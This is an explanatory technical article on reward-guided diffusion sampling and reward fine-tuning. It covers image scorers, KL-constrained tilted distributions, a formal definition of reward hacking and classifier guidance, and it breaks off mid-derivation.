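# Reward-guided diffusion sampling and reward fine-tuning: does staying near the pretrained model limit reward hacking?

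## What are a diffusion model, a learned scorer and a prior-constrained search?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this from a large collection of existing images, and its output resembles that collection, including the poor images. Users mostly want only images that look good or that match a written prompt in every detail. Reward-guided sampling and reward fine-tuning are two families of methods for producing such images. Both use a reward, a number $r(x)$ that represents how good an image $x$ is. Guided sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. It either steers each image towards higher reward during generation or generates many images and keeps those with the highest reward. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model generates high-reward images without further steering.

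The reward usually comes from a scorer, a second network trained on human ratings or choices. A scorer only approximates true quality, meaning what people want from the image. A hard enough search for high reward can end at images where the approximation is bad, which is usually called reward hacking. The usual defence is to keep the search close to the prior, $p_{\text{ref}}$, the distribution of images that the pretrained model generates without steering.

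### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts by ruining pictures. Take a clean image $x_0$, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\;\epsilon .$$

At $t=0$ the image is intact. By $t=5$ its weight in the mixture has fallen below 1%, and the result is almost pure noise. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) uses this schedule for its analysis. Other schedules exist, but this one keeps the formulas short.

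At each noise level $t$ the noisy images have some probability density $p_t$. The score function is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$: the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable fastest. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with a scorer's output.) Nobody can write down $p_t$ for real pictures, but a network can learn the gradient from examples by plain regression. Its input is the noisy image, the level $t$ and usually a prompt, and its target is

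$$-\frac{x_t - e^{-t}x_0}{1-e^{-2t}},$$

which is just the added noise, rescaled and with its sign flipped. Many different clean images could lie behind the same $x_t$, so the network cannot hit every target. Training on squared error drives it to the average of the possible answers, and by a result known as Tweedie's formula that average is exactly the score function. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

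$$\hat{x}_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = e^{t}\left(x_t + (1-e^{-2t})\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\right).$$

A model that has learned the score function also provides an estimate of the finished image at every step of generation. The estimate is an average over possible images, so it looks blurry early on, when many images are still possible, and is almost the final image near the end. Several steering methods depend on this estimate because people build scorers for clean images, and a half-finished sample is mostly noise.

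Generation runs the noising backwards from pure noise, in one of two ways. With a small step $h$ and fresh Gaussian noise $z$, the random version is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + h\left[x_t + 2\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\right] + \sqrt{2h}\;z,$$

and the deterministic version is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + h\left[x_t + \nabla\log p_t(x_t)\right].$$

As the steps shrink, the first becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and the second an ordinary differential equation (ODE). *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives both equations for general noise schedules. *Posterior Flow Matching* (2026) notes that the two produce the same distribution of images at every noise level if the score function is exact and the starting noise has the right distribution. A trained network only approximates the score function.

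The calculation is easy to do by hand if each "picture" is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, $N(0,1)$. Then $p_t$ is $N(0,1)$ at every level and the score function is $-x_t$. The deterministic sampler leaves each number unchanged, while the random one repeatedly pulls it towards zero and adds new noise. Both samplers keep the distribution at $N(0,1)$, even though the individual paths are very different.

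Many recent image generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe the version Qwen-Image-2.0 uses. Noise is added along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, again by squared error. Images are generated by solving $dx_t/dt = v_\theta(x_t,t)$ from $t=1$ back to $t=0$.

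Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a distinct mathematical paradigm, since it transports samples deterministically where diffusion denoises at random. Flow matching is indeed the more general idea, because it can connect any two distributions. For images and Gaussian noise, though, the difference is mostly bookkeeping. *Compression as Adaptation* (2026) points out that the velocity and the score function are both linear in $x_t$ and $\hat{x}_0$, so either one yields the other. On the straight path, writing $v$ for the ideal velocity,

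$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v, \qquad \nabla\log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t + (1-t)\,v}{t}.$$

The conversion has a practical use. Reinforcement learning needs a sampler that tries out random variations, and the ODE offers none. Xu and colleagues therefore describe an equivalent stochastic sampler,

$$dx_t = \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\right]dt + \sigma_t\,dw_t ,$$

where $dw_t$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. By the formula above, the extra term is $-\sigma_t^2/2$ times the score function, just enough to offset the spreading that the noise causes. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, take the same unified view: underneath every formulation they find one learned, time-dependent velocity field that carries noise to data. Results about steering diffusion models therefore mostly carry over to flow-matching ones,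 and "diffusion model" commonly covers both.

### How scorers learn what people like

A scorer starts from a network that already handles images, and training adjusts it until its output tracks human judgements. Those judgements come in two forms. In the pairwise form a person looks at two images for the same prompt and picks one. The scorer then learns under the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that image $x_w$ beats image $x_l$ at $\sigma(r(x_w)-r(x_l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Training minimises

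$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_w)-r(x_l)\big)$$

summed over all the human choices. Only differences enter, so adding 100 to every output would change nothing. In the pointwise form people give each image a mark, say from 1 to 5, and the scorer learns to predict the mark.

Xu and colleagues trained a pointwise scorer on marks for single images and a pairwise scorer on choices between two images, using the same architecture and images from the same pool of generators. They then optimised an image model against each scorer and preferred the results from the pointwise one. They attribute this to marks recording how good an image is, not only which of two is better. The result is only suggestive, because their evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures and the two groups of annotators followed different instructions.

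Most published work uses a handful of public scorers. The data sizes below come from *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which compared such scorers for training an image-repair model. Three of the scorers build on CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts into a common space, so that a picture and its caption are close together. BLIP is another network for images and text, and Qwen2-VL is a language model that also accepts images.

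| Scorer | Base network | Human data | Uses the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | images with human ratings | no |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons | yes |
| PickScore | CLIP | over 500,000 examples of users' choices | yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices on 433,000 pairs | yes |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.5 million pairs | yes |

The aesthetic predictor, the simplest of these, is a small model on top of CLIP's image embeddings. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes it as estimating how much people would like a picture, on a scale of 1 to 10. Its score doesn't depend on the prompt, so a beautiful landscape gets a high score even if the user asked for a bicycle.

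The other scorers differ in who judged the images. ImageReward's raters were experts, and the annotation guide in *ImageReward* (2023) has them label the prompt, label the generated images, and then rank the images against each other. PickScore's data comes from ordinary users of a public website who generated images and chose between them. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), the expert raters marked fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, which makes ImageReward's scores favour prompt-matching more than PickScore's do. The same paper says HPSv3 has about 1 million pairs of data and uses Qwen2.5-VL as its base network, whereas the table gives 1.5 million and Qwen2-VL. *HPSv3++* (2026), which builds directly on HPSv3, also gives Qwen2-VL.

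HPS stands for Human Preference Score. The first version and HPSv2 each fine-tuned CLIP on a dedicated set of human preferences, and the later versions widened the range of image generators in the data. That range matters because generators keep improving after a scorer is frozen. *HPSv3++* measured the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within groups of images. It was 3.53 for groups from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator in HPSv3's training data, and 2.79 for groups from the newer Qwen-Image, which is absent from that data.

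A good part of the gap between the two figures must have come from the scorer, although the newer model's images may also resemble each other more. Further training on human choices between Qwen-Image pictures doubled the second figure to 5.63 but barely changed the first, at 3.65. The new training set has 212,000 pairs. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, which is also the comparison that matters when somebody optimises a generator.

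*DPOK* (2023), an early paper on fine-tuning with rewards, tested how often ImageReward agrees with people, using pairs of images that humans had already judged. Guessing would be right half the time. On simple prompts about colour, ImageReward picked the image people preferred in 86% of 804 pairs. On complex prompts from real users, it did so in 65% of 6,399 pairs. Some of the misses presumably reflect disagreement among people, but ImageReward is still a rough measure of human preference.

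Newer base networks have not removed the problem. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that HPSv3 does substantially worse on tests of visual understanding than the model it was fine-tuned from. Learning to predict preferences apparently made it worse at recognizing what is in an image.

All of these scorers except the original HPS appear in work from 2026, sometimes as training rewards and sometimes only for evaluation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) optimises against PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity. *DreOPD* (2026) reports the same three but keeps the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward out of training as a check. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates with PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, and *Cosmos 3* evaluates with HPSv3 and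 the aesthetic predictor.

Developers with enough resources build their own scorers. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models into separate scorers for prompt-matching, aesthetics and portraits. Rules can also supply a reward. A text-recognition program can measure how much of the requested text appears in the image, and the GenEval benchmark checks whether the image contains the right objects in the right number and colour. The result of such a rule is hard to dispute for the one property it checks, but it doesn't measure anything else in the picture.

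### Why not search without the diffusion model?

The most direct way to use a scorer $r$ is without a generator. This method starts from any array of pixels $x$ and repeats the update $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla r(x)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The updates adjust every pixel to raise the scorer's output, but the result may not look like a picture.

A 512 by 512 pixel colour image is a list of 786,432 numbers, and almost every such list looks like television static. Scorers are trained only on pictures, so their training does not determine what they output for the other lists.

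Small changes also add up over that many numbers. Suppose that near some image the scorer's output is roughly linear and depends equally strongly on each number. Nudging every number slightly in the direction that raises the score then moves the output about 890 times (√786,432) as far as nudges of the same size in random directions typically would. A change too small to see can therefore shift the reward a lot, and many such changes in a row can produce a high-scoring array that is meaningless to people.

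A diffusion model used as a prior assigns static a negligible probability, so a search that only reweights or slightly shifts the model's output stays among images that look like pictures. The search can still favour pictures that the scorer overrates. How much the prior protects against this depends on how close the search stays to it, which requires a measure of distance.

### KL divergence and the tilted distribution

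The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered distribution $p$ and the prior it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right],$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, positive otherwise, and infinite if $p$ generates images that the prior never would.

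Suppose somebody samples from the prior and keeps only the 1% of images with the highest reward. On those images $p$ is 100 times $p_{\text{ref}}$, so the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Discarding only half of the images gives a divergence of about 0.69 nats. KL in this direction heavily penalizes generating images that the prior almost never generates, but only lightly penalizes no longer generating images that it often does, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee that variety is preserved.

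A prior-constrained search can now have a precise goal. Choose the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta>0$ is the weight on staying near the prior. Anil and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but a substitution is enough. Define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right],$$

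and assume that $Z$ is finite. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$. With this in place of $r(x)$, the prior cancels and the objective turns into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $p$. It is never positive and equals zero only at $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique maximiser. This is the tilted distribution, which is the prior with every image reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

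He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on preventing reward hacking in image models, draw out what it implies for any two images:

$$\frac{p^*(x^1)}{p^*(x^2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x^1)-r(x^2)}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies an image's probability relative to another image by $e^2$, about 7.4. If the prior made the higher-reward image ten times less likely, it remains slightly less likely. If the prior made both equally likely, their relative probability depends only on the reward, so the prior does not offset an error in the scorer.

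A constant offset in the reward cancels, as it should for Bradley–Terry scorers, but the reward's scale does not. The same $\beta$ can therefore have a weak effect with one scorer and a very strong effect with another.

A one-dimensional case shows the exchange rate between reward and distance. Let the prior be $N(0,1)$ and the reward $r(x)=x$. The tilted density is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{(x-1/\beta)^2}{2}\right),$$

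which is $N(1/\beta,\,1)$: the whole bell curve slides to the right and keeps its shape. The divergence between two unit-variance Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, here $1/(2\beta^2)$. The average reward has risen from 0 to $1/\beta$, so

$$\text{reward gained} = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} .$$

At $\beta=1$, the gain is 1 and the distance from the prior is half a nat. Doubling the gain quadruples the distance, so the gain is 2 at 2 nats for $\beta=1/2$, and 4 at 8 nats for $\beta=1/4$. At $\beta=1/4$, only about one in 30,000 draws from the prior would match or exceed the typical sample. A scorer trained only on ordinary samples from the prior would have to extrapolate to score such a sample.

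### A definition of reward hacking

He and colleagues define a hackable reward by comparison with the prior. Write $q(x)$ for true quality. The reward $r$ is a hackable proxy for $q$ with respect to $p_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[q] < \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[q] \quad\text{for some}\quad p \in \arg\max_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[r].$$

In words: push the reward as high as it will go, and the images may be worse than if nobody had optimised anything.

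The definition comes from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which also requires the proxy to correlate positively with true quality on samples from the prior (or, in the paper's more general setting, on the behaviour of a "base policy"). He and colleagues leave this condition out. Without it, $r=-q$ would count as a hackable proxy, although nobody would call it a proxy for quality. An earlier definition was too strict because it counted a proxy as safe from hacking only if it equalled the true reward up to scaling, which practically no real proxy does.

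One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator that rewards average speed. Among human drivers, higher speed goes with shorter commutes, but the optimised cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows smoothly while the people on the ramps never complete their commutes.

The Gaussian example, still with $r(x)=x$, can also illustrate the definition if we assume that true quality is $q(x)=x-x^2/4$. On samples from the prior, the correlation between the two is 0.94, far better than one could hope for from a real scorer. Under the tilted distribution with mean $m=1/\beta$, average quality is $m-m^2/4-1/4$. It rises until $m=2$, then falls, returning to the prior's level at $m=4$. For any $\beta$ below 1/4, average quality is therefore lower than with no optimisation, and the loss grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

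Between $m=2$ and $m=4$, quality falls while the reward rises, but this isn't hacking under the formal definition because the result is still better than the prior. Researchers on image models tend to use "hacking" more loosely, for any range where the reward goes up and quality goes down. He and colleagues also include a collapse in variety, though their formula leaves it out. The loose sense is more useful for image models, because a generator that produces the same excellent picture for every request would not count as hacking under the formal definition.

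Neither sense can be measured directly, because $q$ is what people want and no program computes it. The common substitute is a held-out scorer, one not used in the optimisation. If the optimised reward rises and the held-out scores fall, something has probably gone wrong. Held-out scores that don't fall are weaker evidence that the model is fine, because scorers built on the same model may well share its blind spots. The aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all build on CLIP, so a model that exploits one of them could still score well on the others.

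## How does classifier guidance steer sampling?

Reweighting the prior by reward defines a target distribution, but a diffusion model generates images through its score function, so sampling from the target requires a different one. Researchers first worked out how to get such a score function for class labels, for example to make a model that generates all kinds of pictures generate only corgis, without retraining it. Classifier guidance does this with the gradients of a second network, which estimates from a noisy image what the finished picture will show.

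### The guided score function

Write $y$ for the class. Bayes' rule for noisy images at level $t$ reads

$$\log p_t(x_t\mid y) = \log p_t(x_t) + \log p_t(y\mid x_t) - \log p(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so it drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid y) = \nabla\log p_t(x_t) + \nabla\log p_t(y\mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model already supplies the first term on the right. The classifier supplies the second, which is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the probability of class $y$ fastest.

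Classifier guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy pictures, because $p_t(y\mid x_t)$ is the probability that the clean picture behind the noisy $x_t$ belongs to class $y$, and a classifier trained only on clean photos can be unreliable on noisy ones. During training, noise is added to labelled pictures at random levels, and the classifier learns to predict the original label from the noisy picture and the noise level. At the highest levels, nothing of the picture is visible, so with 1,000 equally common classes the correct output is about 0.1% for each class whatever the input. A well-trained classifier therefore barely steers sampling at the start, when the noise is strongest.

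Users can multiply the classifier's gradient by a guidance scale $s$. Since $s\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla\log p(y\mid x)^s$, the scaled gradient belongs to a target proportional to

$$p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s .$$

With $s=1$ this is the distribution of images in class $y$. A larger $s$ favours images that the classifier assigns to class $y$ with high confidence. If two images are equally likely under the prior, but one has a class probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the first is 1.8 times as likely as the second at $s=1$ and about 357 times as likely at $s=10$. This is a tilted distribution with $\log p(y\mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/s$.

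### One sampling step

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, turned this into a practical sampler. Each step goes as follows:

1. The diffusion network takes the current image $x_t$ and outputs the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a Gaussian from which an unguided sampler would draw the next, slightly cleaner image.
2. The classifier takes the same $x_t$ and outputs a probability for every class.
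3. Backpropagation through the classifier yields $g=\nabla\log p_t(y\mid x_t)$, an array of the same size as the image.
4. The sampler draws the next image from $N(\mu+s\Sigma g,\;\Sigma)$.

The shift in the last step comes from multiplying the Gaussian by the class probability. A single step covers so little distance that $\log p_t(y\mid x)$ is close to a straight line over it, with slope $g$. Completing the square then gives

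$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + g^\top(x-\mu) = -\tfrac12(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)+\text{const},$$

which is the same Gaussian with its centre moved by $\Sigma g$. (The derivation takes the slope at $\mu$ and the published algorithm takes it at $x_t$, which makes little difference if the steps are small.) For the random sampler with step size $h$, $\Sigma$ is $2h$ in every direction, so guidance adds $2hs\,g$ to each step.

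The deterministic sampler has no $\Sigma$ to scale the guidance, so Dhariwal and Nichol subtract $\sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,g$ (in our notation) from the network's noise prediction. The rest of the sampler is unchanged.

### Results on ImageNet

Dhariwal and Nichol built their classifier from the downsampling half of the diffusion network's architecture and trained it on ImageNet, a set of labelled photos in 1,000 classes, adding the same noise used to train the diffusion model. They evaluated the generated images with three measures. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the distributions of real and generated images in the feature space of Inception-V3, an image-recognition network, and a lower score is better. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall within the region that real images occupy, so low precision suggests poor image quality. Recall is the fraction of real images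 that fall within the region that generated images occupy, so low recall suggests missing variety.

The table gives their results at 256 by 256 pixels. Unlike the unconditional model, the class-conditional model received the label as an input during training.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
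| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Class-conditional | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The FID of 4.59 beat the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, a leading model of the older adversarial type. Image models have advanced well beyond this 2021 result, and guidance without a separate classifier became a popular alternative soon afterwards. The trade-off in the last two columns is of more lasting interest. In the class-conditional model, each increase in guidance raised precision but lowered recall, and by $s=10$ the loss of variety had made FID worse again.

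In the second row, guidance at a scale of 1 made the unconditional model worse, which is odd. With a perfect classifier and a perfect score function, that scale would sample exactly from the chosen class, so the model should have come close to the unguided class-conditional one. The classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% on the finished images, but Dhariwal and Nichol could see that the images didn't show that class. Raising the scale to 10 increased the probability to nearly 100% and made the images match their class much better.

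The researchers report that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier assigns to a class they don't show. The table supports this claim for the unconditional model, because FID also improved, and FID is computed with a different network from the guiding classifier.

### An accurate classifier can steer badly

Classifiers are trained to output correct probabilities, but guidance uses only the gradient of those probabilities. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) prove that the probabilities can be almost perfect while the gradient is useless. Their construction adds a fine ripple to the true class probability. In their simulation, each image is a list of 50 numbers, and the ripple multiplies the probability by $1+\delta\sin(nx_1)$ over part of the space. This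 changes the probability by at most a fraction $\delta$, but the ripple's slope is about $n\delta$.

With $\delta=1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 cut the classifier's error (its average KL divergence from the true class probabilities) from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With $\delta=1/\sqrt n$, the classifier also became more accurate, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

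Such a classifier is contrived, but the standard loss doesn't penalise the ripple's slope. Sahu and colleagues also prove a bound for smooth classifiers. If the classifier's first and second derivatives obey the same kind of bounds as those of the true probabilities, a KL error of $\varepsilon^2$ keeps the gradient's squared error below $d\varepsilon$ for images of $d$ numbers, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise level. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be improved, so halving this bound requires cutting the KL error about fourfold. They acknowledge that typical deep networks may violate some of the conditions.

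Overconfidence is a more mundane problem. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier computes $p=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ from an internal score $f$. Then

$$\nabla\log p = (1-p)\,\nabla f .$$

At $p=0.99$, only a hundredth of $\nabla f$ is left. If the classifier's confidence gets this high while the image is still half noise, guidance nearly stops while the content is being decided. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) found in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* that, in the most confident quarter of their samples, confidence was close to 1 for most of the sampling process.

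Javid and colleagues' first remedy is to calibrate the guiding classifier. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence belong to the predicted class. They fine-tuned the classifier with a loss that penalises the gap between confidence and correctness. On 10,000 images at 128 by 128 pixels, FID fell from 6.15 to 5.94, precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79 and recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66. The gain is small, and a slightly higher guidance scale might have produced much the same pattern, so this is only modest evidence that calibration itself helps.

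### From a class to a reward

To steer by a reward $r$, start from the tilted distribution of clean images and add noise to it. Write $q(x_t\mid x_0)$ for the density of the noisy image given the clean one. The noisy version of the target has the density

$$p^*_t(x_t) = \frac1Z\int p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\,q(x_t\mid x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x_t)}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t\right],$$

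because $p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\,q(x_t\mid x_0)$ equals $p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0\mid x_t)$. The expectation runs over all the clean images that the prior could still make from $x_t$. Its logarithm, multiplied by $\beta$, is the soft value:

$$V_t(x_t) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t\right].$$

Taking the gradient of $\log p^*_t$ gives the exact steering rule,

$$\nabla\log p^*_t(x_t) = \nabla\log p_t(x_t) + \frac1\beta\nabla V_t(x_t).$$

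Classifier guidance is a special case of reward-guided sampling. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* that when $r=\log p(y\mid x_0)$ and $\beta=1$, the soft value becomes $\log\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid x_0)\mid x_t]$. This equals $\log p_t(y\mid x_t)$, which is what a classifier trained on noisy images learns.

The formula also shows that scaling guidance by $s$ generally only approximates the steering needed to sample from the sharpened target $p(x)p(y\mid x)^s$. The exact steering term is the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid x_0)^s\mid x_t]$, but scaled guidance uses the gradient of $s\log\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid x_0)\mid x_t]$. The two agree at $s=1$, or once $x_t$ determines the class probability of the finished image. Sahu and colleagues observe that people who set $s$ above 1 want convincing pictures and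 don't need exact samples from the class.

Uehara and colleagues write the same rule step by step. The ideal sampler moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ with probability

$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\exp\left(\frac{V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-V_t(x_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole run cancels the intermediate values, leaving the prior, the final reward and a constant. The probabilities sum to one because the soft value obeys the recursion $e^{V_t(x_t)/\beta}=\mathbb{E}[e^{V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\beta}\mid x_t]$. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) also uses this recursion, with separate symbols for the true soft value and its estimates. The distinction matters because computing the true value would require finishing $x_t$ in every possible way and scoring all the results.

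One option is to train a network on noisy samples to approximate the soft value, just as one trains a noisy-image classifier. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds noise to each clean sample in a group, then trains the network so that its outputs on the noisy versions, after a softmax, match the clean samples' exponentiated rewards, normalised within the group. Normalising keeps every training target between 0 and 1, which avoids the numerical trouble caused by raw exponentials, since a reward of 5 at $\beta=0.1$ becomes $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

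Sometimes the diffusion model already contains suitable features. *REPA-G* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) steers flow-matching models towards the content of a reference photo. An extra training objective had pushed the models' internal features on a noisy image to match those that DINOv2, a separate vision network, extracts from the clean image. The similarity between these features and the photo's can then guide sampling, and its gradient is meaningful at every noise level. On a model without this extra training, guidance by internal features using the photo's full feature map worsened FID from 45.0 to 71.4 and precision from 0.50 to 0.33.

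### Scoring the one-step clean estimate

The usual shortcut avoids extra training. It replaces the soft value $V_t(x_t)$ with $r(\hat x_0)$, the reward of the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image, and steers by

$$\frac1\beta\,\nabla_{x_t}\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big) = \frac1\beta\,J^\top\,\nabla r(\hat x_0),$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the estimate changes with the noisy image. In practice the gradient runs backwards through the scorer and then through the diffusion network. This is slow, and Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, note that such methods often need several backward passes per sampling step.

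Diffusion posterior sampling (Chung and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to inverse problems, where one has a damaged or partial measurement $y=\mathcal A(x)+\text{noise}$ of an image $x$ and wants to recover the image. The reward is the negative squared mismatch $-\lVert y-\mathcal A(x)\rVert^2$, evaluated at the clean estimate $\hat x_0$. Universal guidance (Bansal and colleagues, 2023) also uses the clean estimate, but with an off-the-shelf loss instead of a specially trained classifier. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) classifies both as training-free methods.

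The shortcut makes two substitutions, and each causes an error. Suppose a noisy image could still turn into a cat facing left or a cat facing right. Then $\hat x_0$ is a blend of the two, with two faint heads, and the scorer rates that blend even though neither finished image would look like it.

Guidance should use the soft value rather than the average reward of the possible finished images. Suppose half of them have reward 1, half have reward 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The average is 0.5, but the soft value is $0.1\log\frac{e^{10}+1}{2}\approx0.93$, because later steering can favour the half with reward 1. By Jensen's inequality, the soft value is never below the average reward, and the gap grows as the rewards become more spread out or $\beta$ gets smaller.

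Steering depends only on gradients, so a constant gap does no harm. In the one-dimensional example with prior $N(0,1)$ and reward $r(x)=x$, the gap is $(1-e^{-2t})/(2\beta)$ for every $x_t$, and the shortcut is exact. Change the reward to $r(x)=-(x-a)^2/2$, which is highest at some target $a$, and the two steering terms become

$$\text{exact: } -e^{-t}\,\frac{\hat x_0-a}{\beta+1-e^{-2t}}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } -e^{-t}\,\frac{\hat x_0-a}{\beta}.$$

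They point the same way and agree as the noise disappears. But near the start of sampling, with $\beta=0.1$, the shortcut is about 11 times too strong because it doesn't account for how uncertain the finished image still is.

Guo and colleagues prove a more general version for Gaussian data and a noisy linear measurement $y$ of the image. The exact steering term is the gradient of the squared difference between $y$ and the measurement predicted from $\hat x_0$, divided by twice the variance of $y$ given $x_t$, which includes the remaining uncertainty about the image. Their method uses the same squared difference, with a tunable strength at each noise level. On real images, the steering direction can also be wrong. Tuning the strength doesn't fix this, but resampling several candidates during generation can correct some of the error.

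The shortcut still works well for class labels. Javid and colleagues compared methods on 50,000 images at 128 by 128 pixels. Guidance with Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier gave an FID of 2.97. An earlier method that applied ResNet-101, a standard photo classifier, to the clean estimate gave 2.19. Javid and colleagues lowered this to 2.13 by adding a term that discourages the predicted class probabilities from collapsing onto a single class. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut.

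### How a gradient can leave the data

A scorer's gradient covers every pixel direction, including those in which real images don't vary. Guo and colleagues study the consequences in a model where the data lie in a linear subspace of a $D$-dimensional space, and the subspace has a much lower dimension $d$. Each data point has the form $x=Au$, where the columns of $A$ span the subspace.

Naive guidance adds the reward's gradient at the noisy sample, $\nabla r(x_t)$, directly to the score function. Suppose the reward is $r(x)=g^\top x$, with $g$ perpendicular to the subspace containing the data. Every real data point then has reward zero, and moving within the subspace cannot raise it. But the naive gradient is $g$ at every step, and Guo and colleagues prove (for a particular noise schedule) that the average output ends up a substantial distance off the subspace, because the score function's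 pull back towards the data only partly offsets this constant push.

Their alternative, the look-ahead loss, is the squared gap $(y-g^\top\hat x_0)^2$ between a target reward $y$ and the predicted reward of the clean estimate. Its gradient stays in the subspace for any distribution of data on it. The proof is short. The estimate $\hat x_0$ always lies in the subspace and depends on $x_t$ only through $A^\top x_t$, the part of the noisy sample along the subspace. So $\hat x_0=A\,m(A^\top x_t)$ for some function $m$, and the chain rule gives

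$$\nabla_{x_t}\,g^\top\hat x_0 = A\,(\nabla m)^\top A^\top g .$$

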